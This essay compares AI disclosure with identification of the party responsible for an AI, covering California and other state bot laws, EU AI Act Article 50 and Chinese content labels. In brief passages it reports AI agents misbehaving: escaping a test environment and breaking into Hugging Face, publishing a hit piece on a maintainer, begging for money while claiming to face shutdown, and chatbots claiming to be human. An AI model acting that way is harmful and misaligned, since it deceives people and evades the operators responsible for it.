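# Telling People They Face an AI and Identifying Who Is Behind It

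## Two questions about an AI: what it is and who answers for it

AI disclosure tells people that they are dealing with an AI system. Identification links an AI system, or something it did, to a particular responsible person or organisation. California's bot law and Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act deal with disclosure. Older models for identification include number plates and the checks that banks run on new customers. The difference between disclosure and identification mattered little when most chatbots were on the website of the company that ran them, because visitors could easily see that they were using a chatbot and who ran it. It matters more with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code, with little supervision, because they can contact people away from the operator's website, such as by email.

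In a hypothetical case, a clerk at a chemical supplier receives an email ordering twenty kilograms of a reagent that has ordinary uses in making dyes and also a harmful one. The email gives a self-storage site as the delivery address, offers payment in advance, and ends with the line "I am an AI."

That line helps the clerk, who now knows that the friendly phrasing is no evidence of a friendly person and that the order may rest on an instruction the software misread. She can ask for a human to confirm it, or refuse to deal with software at all. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) justify Article 50(1) on similar grounds, saying that people who know they are dealing with an AI can make informed decisions, avoid relying on it too heavily and adjust their trust.

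But she still can't call anyone. If the payment was made with a stolen card, the supplier has nobody to sue. If the agent gets stuck and sends the same order four hundred times, she can block the address, but she doesn't know who could switch the agent off. And if another order arrives on Thursday from a different address, also ending "I am an AI", she can't tell whether the two are connected.

Every honest agent sends the same notice, so the notice cannot show which agent sent it or who owns that agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about Article 50(1). Someone who has received the notice may still not know which system they are facing, and after an incident an investigator may not know whom to investigate or whom to contact to shut the system down.

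The clerk's four missing abilities also require different information. To sue, the supplier needs to identify a legal person and their address. To stop the agent, it needs to know who can turn the agent off. To link Tuesday's order to Thursday's, it needs only an agent identifier, not a name. An agent identifier is a string or credential attached to an agent's actions that distinguishes it from other agents.

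In the reverse case, an order might come through the purchasing account of a paint maker that the supplier has served for ten years, with no mention of AI. The supplier's clerk can call the paint maker, complain to it, sue it and compare the order with past ones, but she does not know whether a person or a program filled in the form.

### Who is behind an agent

"Who is behind it?" sounds like a question with one answer. In the chemical case it can have five.

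- The provider develops the AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Here that is a software company selling a purchasing agent by subscription.
- The deployer decides to use the system and how. Here that is a procurement firm that buys materials for small manufacturers and has put the agent on its order desk.
- The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts: the paint maker that asked the procurement firm for reagent.
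- The operator runs the agent and can stop it: an IT contractor who looks after the procurement firm's systems.
- The compute provider rents out the computers: a cloud company that has never heard of the paint maker.

The Commission's guidelines allow this kind of split. A deployer needs authority over whether and how the system is used, but not necessarily technical control, and it remains the deployer when contractors run the system on its behalf. A company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, neither is the paint maker. A longer chain can have two deployers, with one running the system for the other, who modifies it and serves it to users. In a much shorter chain, a sole trader who runs a downloaded agent on her own computer is the deployer, principal and operator, as well as the computer's owner.

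Sources use the same words for different parties, especially "operator". In the AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, "operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, so the contractor who can shut the system down may not be an operator in law. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for whoever builds and deploys the agent and holds the account with the company hosting the model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployer" for the entity that runs an AI system and serves it to users, which in the chemical case is closer to the software company than to the procurement firm.

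Which of the five the supplier needs depends on what went wrong. If a bill is unpaid, it will pursue the buyer, which may be the procurement firm or the paint maker. To stop a runaway agent, it needs to reach the contractor; if the contractor is asleep, the software company may be able to suspend the account, and the cloud company can shut down the machines. If somebody wanted the reagent for a poisoning, the police will look for the person who asked for it, who may have lied to everyone else in the chain. Identification therefore always raises the question of whom it leads to. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists two things for an investigator to establish: which system was responsible, and under whose authority it was acting.

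A model's name tells people at best part of what an AI is, and it doesn't tell them who answers for it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a household whose AI assistants, told to speed up the internet connection, end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The trail leads to an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody claims. The household and the FBI lack what the paper calls "thin" identity, a tie between each action of an AI and some human principal. A product name is also easy to fake, since any attacker can copy it into a request.

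### Disclosed, identified, both or neither

Because an answer to one question does not settle the other, all four combinations occur.

| | A responsible party can be found | No responsible party can be found |
|---|---|---|
| **AI disclosed** | A bank's named chatbot, labelled as a virtual assistant, on the bank's own website | A social media account that says it is a bot but names no owner |
| **AI not disclosed** | Software clicking through a web shop inside a customer's logged-in account | An anonymous account, run by an AI, posing as a human |

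The email to the chemical supplier belongs at the top right, and real messages of this kind have started to arrive. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published one whose sender claimed to be an autonomous instance of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. The sender listed its rules, which included never claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked and not borrowing its operator's identity. Schneier thus received a disclosure but could not tell who the operator was. The email was his only evidence that the disclosure was true, and a person could have typed the same text.

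Knowing an AI's name is not the same as knowing who answers for it. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, described how he rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun, which then published an attack on his character. He knew he was dealing with an AI and what it called itself, but not who owned it. The operator came forward later.

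In *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam*, Poldrack (2026) described a correspondence that began with praise for his book, sent from an address in a best-selling author's name. He concluded that a scammer was running it with a language model, so he had been misled about both what was writing to him and who was behind it. Agents also mix admitting that they are AI with pretending to be human. In *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, Tangermann (2026) reported emails in which AI agents begged for $20, wrote that they faced shutdown without it, and sometimes pretended to be children.

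The bottom-left cell is the easiest to overlook because nothing about it looks suspicious. The shop knows whose account it is and can ring the customer, but its records may look the same whether she clicked or her software did. If she runs three agents, the shop sees one busy customer. Chan and colleagues observe in their paper on IDs that user accounts separate the activities of AI systems only when the systems belong to different users.

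### Who gets to see the name

The table's yes-or-no treatment of identification is too coarse, because a responsible party can be known to the recipient (the person or online service that an agent deals with), to a platform in between, or only to an investigator with legal authority.

Any of the three could happen with the chemical order. The email might carry the paint maker's name and telephone number. The order might come through an online marketplace that checked the buyer's papers but shows the supplier only a username. Or the email might carry a number that means nothing to the clerk or the marketplace, but that a court can have matched to a name. Identification is public when the recipient or the general public can read the name. It is held in reserve when someone keeps the name on file and opens the file only under set conditions. Opening the file is a form of unmasking, which means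 revealing the legal identity of someone who spoke or acted anonymously.

American drones are an everyday example of identification that doesn't publicly reveal who is behind a device. *Remote Identification of Drones*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, sets out a rule under which most drones broadcast identification and location information in flight. Other parties can receive the signal, but the FAA says that it contains no name or address and that only the agency and law enforcement can match it to a registration.

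China has built a similar system for AI agents, with more safeguards. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. The national system is scheduled for public launch in the third quarter of 2026. A person verifies their identity once and then links each agent to it. The Ministry of Public Security holds the identity but not the link to the agent; the State Information Center, another government body, holds the link but not the identity. Platforms and trading partners hold neither, and a legal authority that wants the name has to compel both agencies. The designers concede that nothing mathematical enforces this separation, so a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone in the system. They also admit that a file can lead to a straw man, a real legal person who is not the one responsible. The paper predates the launch and contains no measurements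 of the system's performance.

Under such a scheme the clerk still has nobody to call, but she has something to give the police. She may also get the agent stopped without learning a name. In the protocol that Chocron and colleagues propose, the company hosting the model searches its logs for the account behind an agent, and can then warn the account holder or suspend the account. The authorities obtain the holder's details through legal process. The researchers illustrate the need with a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own test, but Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that it should contact OpenAI. The source became clear only when the two companies connected their investigations.

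### Catastrophic risk and the positions in dispute

Most bad orders end in an unpaid invoice, but advocates and critics also argue about much larger harms, including catastrophic risk. This is the risk of AI leading to mass casualties or damage on that scale. It covers misuse, in which people use an AI system to cause the harm, and loss of control, in which an AI system causes harm that the people meant to control it cannot prevent or stop.

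The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise treats malicious use and loss of control under separate headings. The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets the threshold for such harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve an advanced model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

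In the chemical case, misuse means that a customer wants the reagent for a weapon, so the supplier and the police need to be able to trace that person. Loss of control could mean that the agent keeps buying the reagent after the paint maker has cancelled, even though no customer wants it. The person behind the agent may then be as surprised as the clerk, and switching the agent off quickly matters more than knowing whom to sue.

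Views on the two duties fall roughly into five positions:

- People should know when they are dealing with a machine, so that they can decide how far to trust it and whether to deal with it at all.
- Every consequential action by an agent should lead to someone who can answer for it, because courts and regulators cannot hold an unknown person to account.
- A duty to disclose AI should stop at that, because a notice that also names the person behind the software would end anonymity for people with good reasons to want it.
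- One notice should do both jobs, as in the Commission's guidelines, under which AI agents are to disclose their artificial nature and the person for whom they act.
- Neither duty will do much against catastrophe, because an attacker will leave out the notice and lie about the name, and an AI system that has escaped control may do the same.

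## The case for telling people they face a machine

Supporters of AI disclosure argue that people who mistake software for a human may misjudge what information it has, why it seems friendly and whether its promises will be kept. Assembly Member Wilson, who introduced a California bill on bots in 2025, treats knowing as a right. In a statement printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410*, an analysis of her bill, she argues that Californians should know "who—or what" they are interacting with online. The bill would have told them that they were dealing with a bot, but not who was behind it.

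The demand for disclosure is older than today's chatbots. In 2017 Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, proposed in the New York Times that an AI system should have to disclose clearly that it is not human. The following year Google demonstrated Duplex, a program that phoned a hair salon and booked an appointment in a voice with human-sounding hesitations. The employee who answered gave no sign of knowing she was talking to software. Critics called the demonstration deceptive, and within days Google promised to build disclosure into the product.

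One argument for disclosure is that it helps people judge how far to trust what they are talking to. The European Commission's reasons for Article 50(1) include helping people avoid relying too heavily on AI. The Californian committee worried that people who come to see a chatbot as human-like grow careless with personal information. The California State Association of Psychiatrists, which supported Wilson's bill, warned that undisclosed bots in online psychiatric support could spread misinformation, breach confidentiality and keep patients from real care. The argument holds even if a machine's advice is sometimes at least as good as a person's. A patient may have good reasons to confide in a program, but she can weigh its advice properly only if she knows where it came from.

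Supporters also object to the deception itself, even when the advice is good, because a person who would have refused to talk to a machine has lost that choice. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, reproduces a Senate analysis that cites an example from WIRED. Meta had released a chatbot called Max, modelled on the chef Roy Choi. The label "AI by Meta" appeared under its picture, but when reporters asked Max whether it was an AI, it answered that it was a real private chef. Wilson wanted to require chatbots to answer this question truthfully, as well as to disclose at the start, because a labelled chatbot can still claim to be human.

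People disagree about how far the duty should reach. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Assembly committee that requiring a notice on every chatbot, deceptive or not, serves no significant interest and violates free-speech rights. The committee's staff replied that the case for disclosure is strong wherever a person might reasonably mistake a bot for a human. Wilson then agreed to limit her bill to such bots, which excluded cartoon characters in video games.

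A developer can easily provide a simple notice, either as the bot's first message or in a banner beside the chat box. It takes more work to keep a bot from hiding that it is an AI when someone presses it to. WIRED's reporters got a customer-service voice bot from Bland AI to agree that a patient would not find out she was talking to an AI, although the bot had instructions to disclose this. In a similar role-play, OpenAI's voice bot did not pretend to be human. The comparison suggests that developers can prevent such deception but have to test for it.

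A notice also doesn't reveal anyone's name. Someone who runs an account that posts earthquake alerts or mocks a government can write "bot" in the profile and stay anonymous. People who distrust registers and identity checks can therefore support AI disclosure without compromising on anonymity.

The committee's staff conceded that bad actors would probably not disclose their bots, but hoped that notices from everyone else would teach consumers how common bots are and make them more vigilant. That may happen, but people who get used to bots reliably identifying themselves may also become more likely to mistake an undisclosed bot for a person.

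### California's bot law, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), or SB 1001, made California the first American jurisdiction with a law on bots. Its central ban, in the California Code's *Section 17941* (2019), has applied since 1 July 2019. Lawmakers had in mind both the 2016 presidential election and bots sold in bulk to pad follower counts. Russian agents posted more than 131,000 messages on Twitter before the election, and their Facebook posts reached 126 million users, according to a legislative analysis that the lawyer Richard Schwartz cites in ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure*.

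A person breaks the law only if they use a bot to communicate or interact online with someone in California and intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The purpose must be to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

The law defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". The definition doesn't require AI, so a ten-line script that reposts slogans qualifies. Schwartz suggests that a customer-service account might not qualify if an employee takes over after a few automated exchanges. The law also defines "person" to include corporations, so a company could try to argue that its bot's posts are the result of a person, namely the company. A court would probably reject this reading because it would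 exempt most commercial bots.

**Intent.** Schwartz illustrates the problem with @chp_la, an account that posts automated alerts about the California Highway Patrol. Its owner could hide the automation in order to fool readers without breaking the law, because the alerts don't sell anything or influence votes. The law's wording about content narrows the ban further. Suppose the agent in the chemical case signs its email "Maria, purchasing", orders twenty kilograms of reagent and pays for it. The clerk is misled about who wrote to her but not about the order, and on a plain reading the law does not forbid that. The law may not cover the email at all, since it defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application.

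The law does not cover a chatbot that poses as a friend or therapist but has nothing to sell and no candidate to promote. Many of the cases that now trouble legislators involve such chatbots.

The law's ban applies to any public-facing website or application, whatever its size. Schwartz concludes that it covers only bots on social media platforms large enough to meet the law's definition of an "online platform", which is a public-facing site or application with at least 10 million monthly American visitors or users for most of the past year. The enacted text does not support him, because that term matters only in the exemption for service providers.

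**Service providers.** That exemption frees the service providers of online platforms, including web hosts and internet service providers, from any duty under the law. An earlier draft would have made social media platforms investigate users' reports and remove malicious bots, but legislators dropped this requirement. The duty rests on whoever uses the bot. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, notes that the bot's creator has no liability under the law and that courts may find it extremely difficult to get jurisdiction over individual internet users. Enforcing the disclosure rule therefore depends on identification, because nobody can hold the owner of an unlabelled account responsible without finding out who runs it.

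Under the ban's safe harbour, anyone who discloses that the bot is a bot escapes liability. The notice must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. Schwartz thinks the word "bot" in an account's name or biography would probably be enough, and Epiq, a legal services company, thinks a line at the bottom of a post should be.

Neither form of notice has to name who is behind the machine. Someone could run an account called Ballot Bot, urge Californians to reject a measure on grounds they know to be false, and satisfy SB 1001 with a one-word disclosure in the profile. Fraud or election laws might still apply, but SB 1001 would let the owner stay anonymous. California's older rule for automated telephone calls is stricter. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the call must open with a live, natural voice giving the name, address and telephone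 number of any business or organisation behind it, and disclosing any artificial voice in the recording that follows.

SB 1001 also names no enforcer and sets no penalty. Schwartz doubts that private citizens could sue under it, because California's courts look for evidence that legislators intended private suits, and the law's history contains none. Epiq says violators could be fined up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law. While the bill was pending, an Assembly committee estimated that the state's Department of Justice would spend tens of thousands of dollars on investigations and prosecutions. ABTL's article equates that to less than one full-time lawyer a year.

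More than seven years after the law took effect, there appears to be no public record of anyone enforcing it. It is more likely that nobody has tried than that the owners of deceptive bots have all added labels, because the law names no enforcer and requires so much proof of intent.

### Later American laws

Wilson's bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), would have filled most of these gaps. It would have required anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously to ensure that the bot disclosed what it was at first contact, answered truthfully when asked, and did not try to mislead people about its nature. The duty would have applied regardless of intent and whether or not the conversation concerned a sale or a vote. The bill would also have let public prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation and removed the exemption for service providers. Microsoft supported the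 bill and the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2, but the Senate's appropriations committee held it back on 29 August 2025, according to CalMatters. It went no further, so the 2018 wording still stands.

Legislators have had more success with companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance over many conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) places its duties on the "operator", which it defines as whoever makes a companion platform available to users in the state. The operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise believe that the chatbot was human. It must always notify users it knows are minors, and remind them at least every three hours. Bots used only for customer service are exempt. Unlike SB 1001, this law expressly lets injured people sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

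California has already revised its chatbot law. On 10 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the measure. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps the general notice but replaces the rules for minors. From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must give them a notice in suitable language and repeat it during long conversations. They must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion.

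Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine as the states that passed chatbot laws in 2025. New York's law, as enacted, requires AI companions to disclose that they are AI at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. Maine's broader law forbids businesses to use a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless they give clear notice.

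According to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*, Utah first required people in certain regulated occupations to disclose their use of AI at the outset, while in some other consumer dealings disclosure was required only if the consumer asked. Disclosing only when asked costs businesses less, but it doesn't help consumers who never suspect they are dealing with a machine.

Oregon and Washington followed with companion-chatbot laws in March 2026, both taking effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2026). Oregon's law lets people sue for $1,000 per violation (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists 11 states with laws on consumer chatbots by June but leaves out Utah, Maine and New Hampshire, so any total depends on what counts as a chatbot law.

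Companion laws don't need to require naming the company, because users of a companion app have usually signed up with that company.

### What Article 50(1) requires

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, although *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that penalties for high-risk AI are on hold. Article 50(1) requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are interacting with AI, whereas California's bot law regulates the person who uses a bot.

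In the chemical case, the duty therefore falls on the software company that sells the purchasing agent, not on the procurement firm or the paint maker. The company must make sure that the notice works whoever its customers are. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, a business also becomes a provider if it modifies somebody else's system and puts the result into service under its own name. Providers of free and open-source AI systems have the same duty, but those who publish only components, such as a bare model, do not. Whoever turns the components into a system and offers it must build in the notice.

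This arrangement is well suited to the Bland AI problem. A customer who wants a bot to pass as human has to get around a feature the provider built in, and the provider is usually easier for a regulator to find than the customer.

#### The aims

According to the Commission, Article 50 of the AI Act aims to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud, and to limit damage to democratic processes and trust in society. The Commission draws these aims from the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles. It also mentions personal autonomy and human dignity.

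The notice should be judged by these aims, which do not include preventing mass casualties or tracing the person behind a system. The guidelines contain one link to larger dangers. For general-purpose models that present what the act calls systemic risk, the Commission says that measures built into the model to identify AI interactions may form part of the provider's wider work to reduce that risk.

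#### Which systems are covered

Four conditions must hold before the duty applies:

- The software must be an AI system. An ordinary out-of-office reply does not qualify, and neither does a rule-based quick answer, so some bots that fall under California's law are outside the European one.
- The provider must intend it to interact, so that it and a person can respond to each other. The system may open the exchange, as it does when an agent sends an unexpected email. A spam filter does not interact in this sense.
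- The interaction must be direct. If a support worker uses AI to help her write to a customer, the customer is dealing with her. The mere possibility that a human could step in does not remove the duty, however. Someone must have properly reviewed the AI's output and sent it.
- The other party must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or a machine.

The last condition excludes machine-to-machine traffic, such as background calls between AI systems whose output is not meant to reach a human. Article 50(1) requires notice if the paint maker's agent emails the clerk, but not if the agent places its order through the supplier's ordering software with no person involved. The article protects people, so online services have to find out for themselves whether a visitor is automated.

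Providers of AI agents often cannot know in advance whom their agents will deal with. When they cannot, the Commission says they should design and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to deal with a human, including one who represents a company. The agent should also remind its own user that it is an AI at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation. The Commission also wants agents to name the person they act for, which goes well beyond the basic notice.

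#### The exceptions

Providers need not tell people they are interacting with an AI when this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a phrase from European consumer law. To rely on this exception, a provider must work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside the target audience, and then ask whether an average member of that group would realise it is an AI.

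The European Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases where there is almost no doubt that people are dealing with an AI. People may know that chatbots exist without recognising one when they meet it. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A helpdesk chatbot does not qualify if customers may mistake its replies for a person's, and neither does a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal. The provider cannot rely on the exception if children or people with cognitive disabilities might use the system and find it less obvious that it is an AI.

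A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. It allows an AI undercover agent to pose as a human. It can extend to public authorities other than the police if the law authorising the system contains safeguards for other people's rights. A chatbot that the public uses to report crimes must still disclose that it is an AI.

#### When and how to give the notice

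People must get the notice by their first interaction, and in most cases one prominent notice is enough. The Commission expects reminders where the risks are greater, as with children, AI companions, financial or health advice, and agents whose actions a user needs to control. A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused. Max's answer to the reporters would break this rule, even with the label under its picture.

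Providers can choose the form. A sentence at the start of a chat will do, and so will a label at the top of an email or a spoken announcement on a call. The guidelines also rule several things out:

- A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, because people need the information during the interaction.
- An invisible watermark is not enough, because the user cannot perceive it.
- Calling the system an "assistant" is too ambiguous, since human beings are assistants too.
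- A general statement that a website uses AI does not tell visitors which of its services they are talking to.
- A distinctive tone on a telephone call can support a spoken notice but cannot replace it.

The Commission also warns against overusing banners, since people stop noticing ones they see everywhere. It recommends standard labels but does not require them.

#### Fines and enforcement

John's *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* identifies the enforcers as national market surveillance authorities, the Commission's AI Office for systems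 under its supervision, and the European Data Protection Supervisor for EU institutions.

By early December 2026 none of these bodies appeared to have announced a fine or a formal investigation under Article 50(1). Four months is a short time to build a case, so the lack of announcements is weaker evidence of neglect than California's seven-year record.

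## Labels on AI-made content and whom they name

Article 50(1) covers conversations, but people also come across AI-made pictures, recordings and articles when nobody is there to ask about them. For these, lawmakers have turned to content labels, visible or machine-readable marks showing that AI made a text, image, sound or video.

Labels are meant to protect trust in information. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary rulebook for companies under the EU's AI Act, argue that people find it increasingly difficult to distinguish synthetic content from human work, and that this damages trust in information generally. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, wrote that Meta decided to sign because people need tools to identify AI-generated media as it becomes more photorealistic. Marking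 is also practical because a company can build the mark into its software once and have it appear on every file, including those of users who would never add a label themselves.

DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) compares labels on AI-made content to the hallmarks on English silver, which show that the metal is sterling, where and when it was tested, and, through the silversmith's initials, who made the piece. The maker of an AI-made video could be the company whose software generated it, the person who typed the instructions, or perhaps an employer who wanted it. China, the EU and California have each had to decide which of these, if any, the label should identify.

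### China's labels

China's labelling Measures, which AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) reproduces in English, have applied since 1 September 2025. They require visible labels, which users can see or hear, and hidden labels, which software writes into the file. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a review of roughly their first ten months, explains that all AI-generated content must carry the hidden label, but only content that might confuse or mislead the public must also carry the visible one.

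A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out what the visible label must look like in each medium. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* gives a full translation:

- **Text** needs a phrase such as "AI-generated", or a superscript "AI", at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable place in between.
- **Images** need a phrase at an edge or corner, in characters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. On a picture 1,080 pixels high and 1,920 wide, that means 54 pixels.
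- **Audio** needs either a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".
- **Video** needs a phrase on the opening frame, lasting at least two seconds at normal speed and following the same 5% rule.
- **Virtual scenes** need a phrase on the opening frame.
- **Chat windows and similar interfaces** need a phrase that stays on the screen, either beside the content or elsewhere in the window.

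None of these labels has to include the name of a company or a person. Companies are identified in the hidden label, a short string in the file's metadata (descriptive information stored inside the file). The hidden label has five compulsory elements. The first is a number for AI status: 1 if AI made the content, 2 if it may have, and 3 if someone only suspects it did. The next two are the name or code of the company that generated the content and the unique number that company gives it. The last two are the name or code of the platform that distributes the content and the platform's own number for it. The label has no field for the user.

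The label also has two spare fields, which companies may leave empty, for security information such as a digital signature that lets software check that nobody has altered the label. Without a signature, someone who knows how to edit metadata could replace one company's code with another's, and software reading the label could not detect the forgery. The Measures forbid people to maliciously forge, alter, hide or remove labels, or to supply tools for doing so.

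#### Files without a visible label

Article 9 of the Measures lets users ask for content without the visible label. The provider may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user must label the content and is responsible for how it is used. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months.

The English translations differ on what these logs contain. AGORA's mentions only "relevant logs". A rougher translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025) adds that they include "information on the provided objects", a literal translation of a Chinese phrase for whoever received the content. On that reading, Article 9 requires a record of the user, but the company keeps it in its own logs rather than in the file.

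According to OCPL, the hidden label must stay in the file even when the visible one is removed. Dreamina, ByteDance's image and video service, uses this arrangement commercially by giving free users watermarked files and paying users unwatermarked ones. OCPL also describes a general duty on providers to log everything they produce, although the Measures mention logs only in Article 9.

Six months is a minimum, so a provider may delete the record after that. Somebody who discovers a fake video of herself in the seventh month may find that the hidden label leads to a company that no longer has a record of who requested the video.

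#### One video from generation to reposting

Suppose Lin, a student in Chengdu, asks an AI video app to generate a ten-second clip of a flooded metro station. She posts it on a short-video platform, and a stranger reposts it on a blogging platform.

1. The app's company puts the visible label on the opening frame. In the hidden label it writes a 1 for AI status, its own code and a content number. No platform has handled the file yet, so the company repeats its code and number in the platform's fields.
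2. Lin uploads the file. The short-video platform has to check the hidden label, and when it finds the 1, it must add a prominent notice around the video. It also writes its own code and number into the platform's fields.
3. The stranger downloads the file and uploads it to the blogging platform, which goes through the same steps. The standard provides one pair of platform fields and allows only one hidden label per file, so the blogging platform's code would apparently overwrite the short-video platform's. The code of the app's company survives, but the file no longer shows where Lin first posted it.

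The third step changes if the stranger records the screen instead of downloading the file, because the recording is a new file without the hidden label. If the stranger declares that the video is AI-made, the blogging platform must add a notice that it may be. If the stranger doesn't declare this but the platform detects the visible label or other traces of AI, the platform must add a notice that it suspects the video is AI-made. In both cases, the platform must also write its own code into the new file, but it has no company code to copy.

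If the hidden label survives, the people and companies involved can learn different things:

- A viewer sees that AI made the video, and sees the name of whichever account posted it. The account name comes from the platform and may be a pseudonym.
- Anyone who opens the metadata can read the codes and numbers, but may need a register to turn a code into a company's name.
- The short-video platform can match its own number to Lin's account.
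- The blogging platform knows the stranger's account and has no record of Lin.
- The app's company can match its content number to Lin's account, provided that it has kept the records.
- The police can start with the code, go to the app's company and ask for the account. China's real-name rules then help them get from the account to Lin.

The hidden label is like the serial number on a power tool, which identifies the manufacturer, but identifies the buyer only if the manufacturer kept a record of the sale.

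### The EU's machine-readable marks

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate content to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-made, so a mark that nobody can check does not satisfy the law. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December 2026. Files made before 2 August 2026 do not need a mark.

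The duty does not cover standard editing or changes that do not alter the substance. According to the European Commission, a system need not mark the result when it corrects spelling, translates a text or blurs a face in a photograph. It must mark the result when it summarises a text or removes a person from a photograph in a way that changes the photograph's meaning.

Under the Commission's guidelines, marking and detection focus on how the content came about, "not on who created the content". Citing the EU's data protection rules, the Commission adds that companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. Providers also do not have to record a file's full history. If Lin had used a European app, the compulsory mark would have shown that AI made the flooded station, but the app's company should not have included her name in the mark.

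The Code of Practice fills in the details for companies that sign it. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories add two marks to most images, audio and video: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, a pattern embedded in the content itself and harder to separate from it. TechInformed points out that one mark is not enough, because people can remove the metadata along with the signature that would have exposed any tampering.

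Bontcheva and colleagues sort the information in the metadata into three levels of obligation:

- Signatories must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. They must sign this information and, where the system has a clock, add the time.
- They are encouraged to add the name of the AI system, the name of the provider and the time of generation.
- They may add the identifier and version number of the underlying model.

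The list does not include user data. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, had complained that the second draft contained no privacy wording for signed metadata, and asked that the metadata exclude personally identifiable information by default. The final text comes close to this by encouraging richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If such information is strictly necessary, or a user asks for it, the Code recommends putting it in a separate place in the metadata. Signatories may also keep logs of what their systems produce, but the Code limits these logs to the output and creates no general commitment to keep users' prompts.

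A company can therefore follow the Code without writing its name in the file, but the mark will often reveal the company anyway. Each signatory must offer a tool that recognises content from its own system, so a positive result from that tool shows whose system made the file. Signed metadata also needs a signing certificate, which normally identifies the signer, although the signer may be an outside firm that supplies the marking technology. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, reads the Code's requirements as fitting only one existing technology, the C2PA standard for signed records of a file's origin.

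Someone checking a suspicious picture that has no metadata may now have to try one company's tool after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their tools work together, either through a common standard for sending queries to the right tool or by adding a public signpost to the content. A signpost would make the company even easier to find, but it wouldn't help identify the user.

China requires the company's name or code in the metadata but no signature to protect it, while the EU's Code requires a signature but makes the name optional.

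### Deepfakes and news in the EU

Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to disclose deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear without special tools, so deployers cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark.

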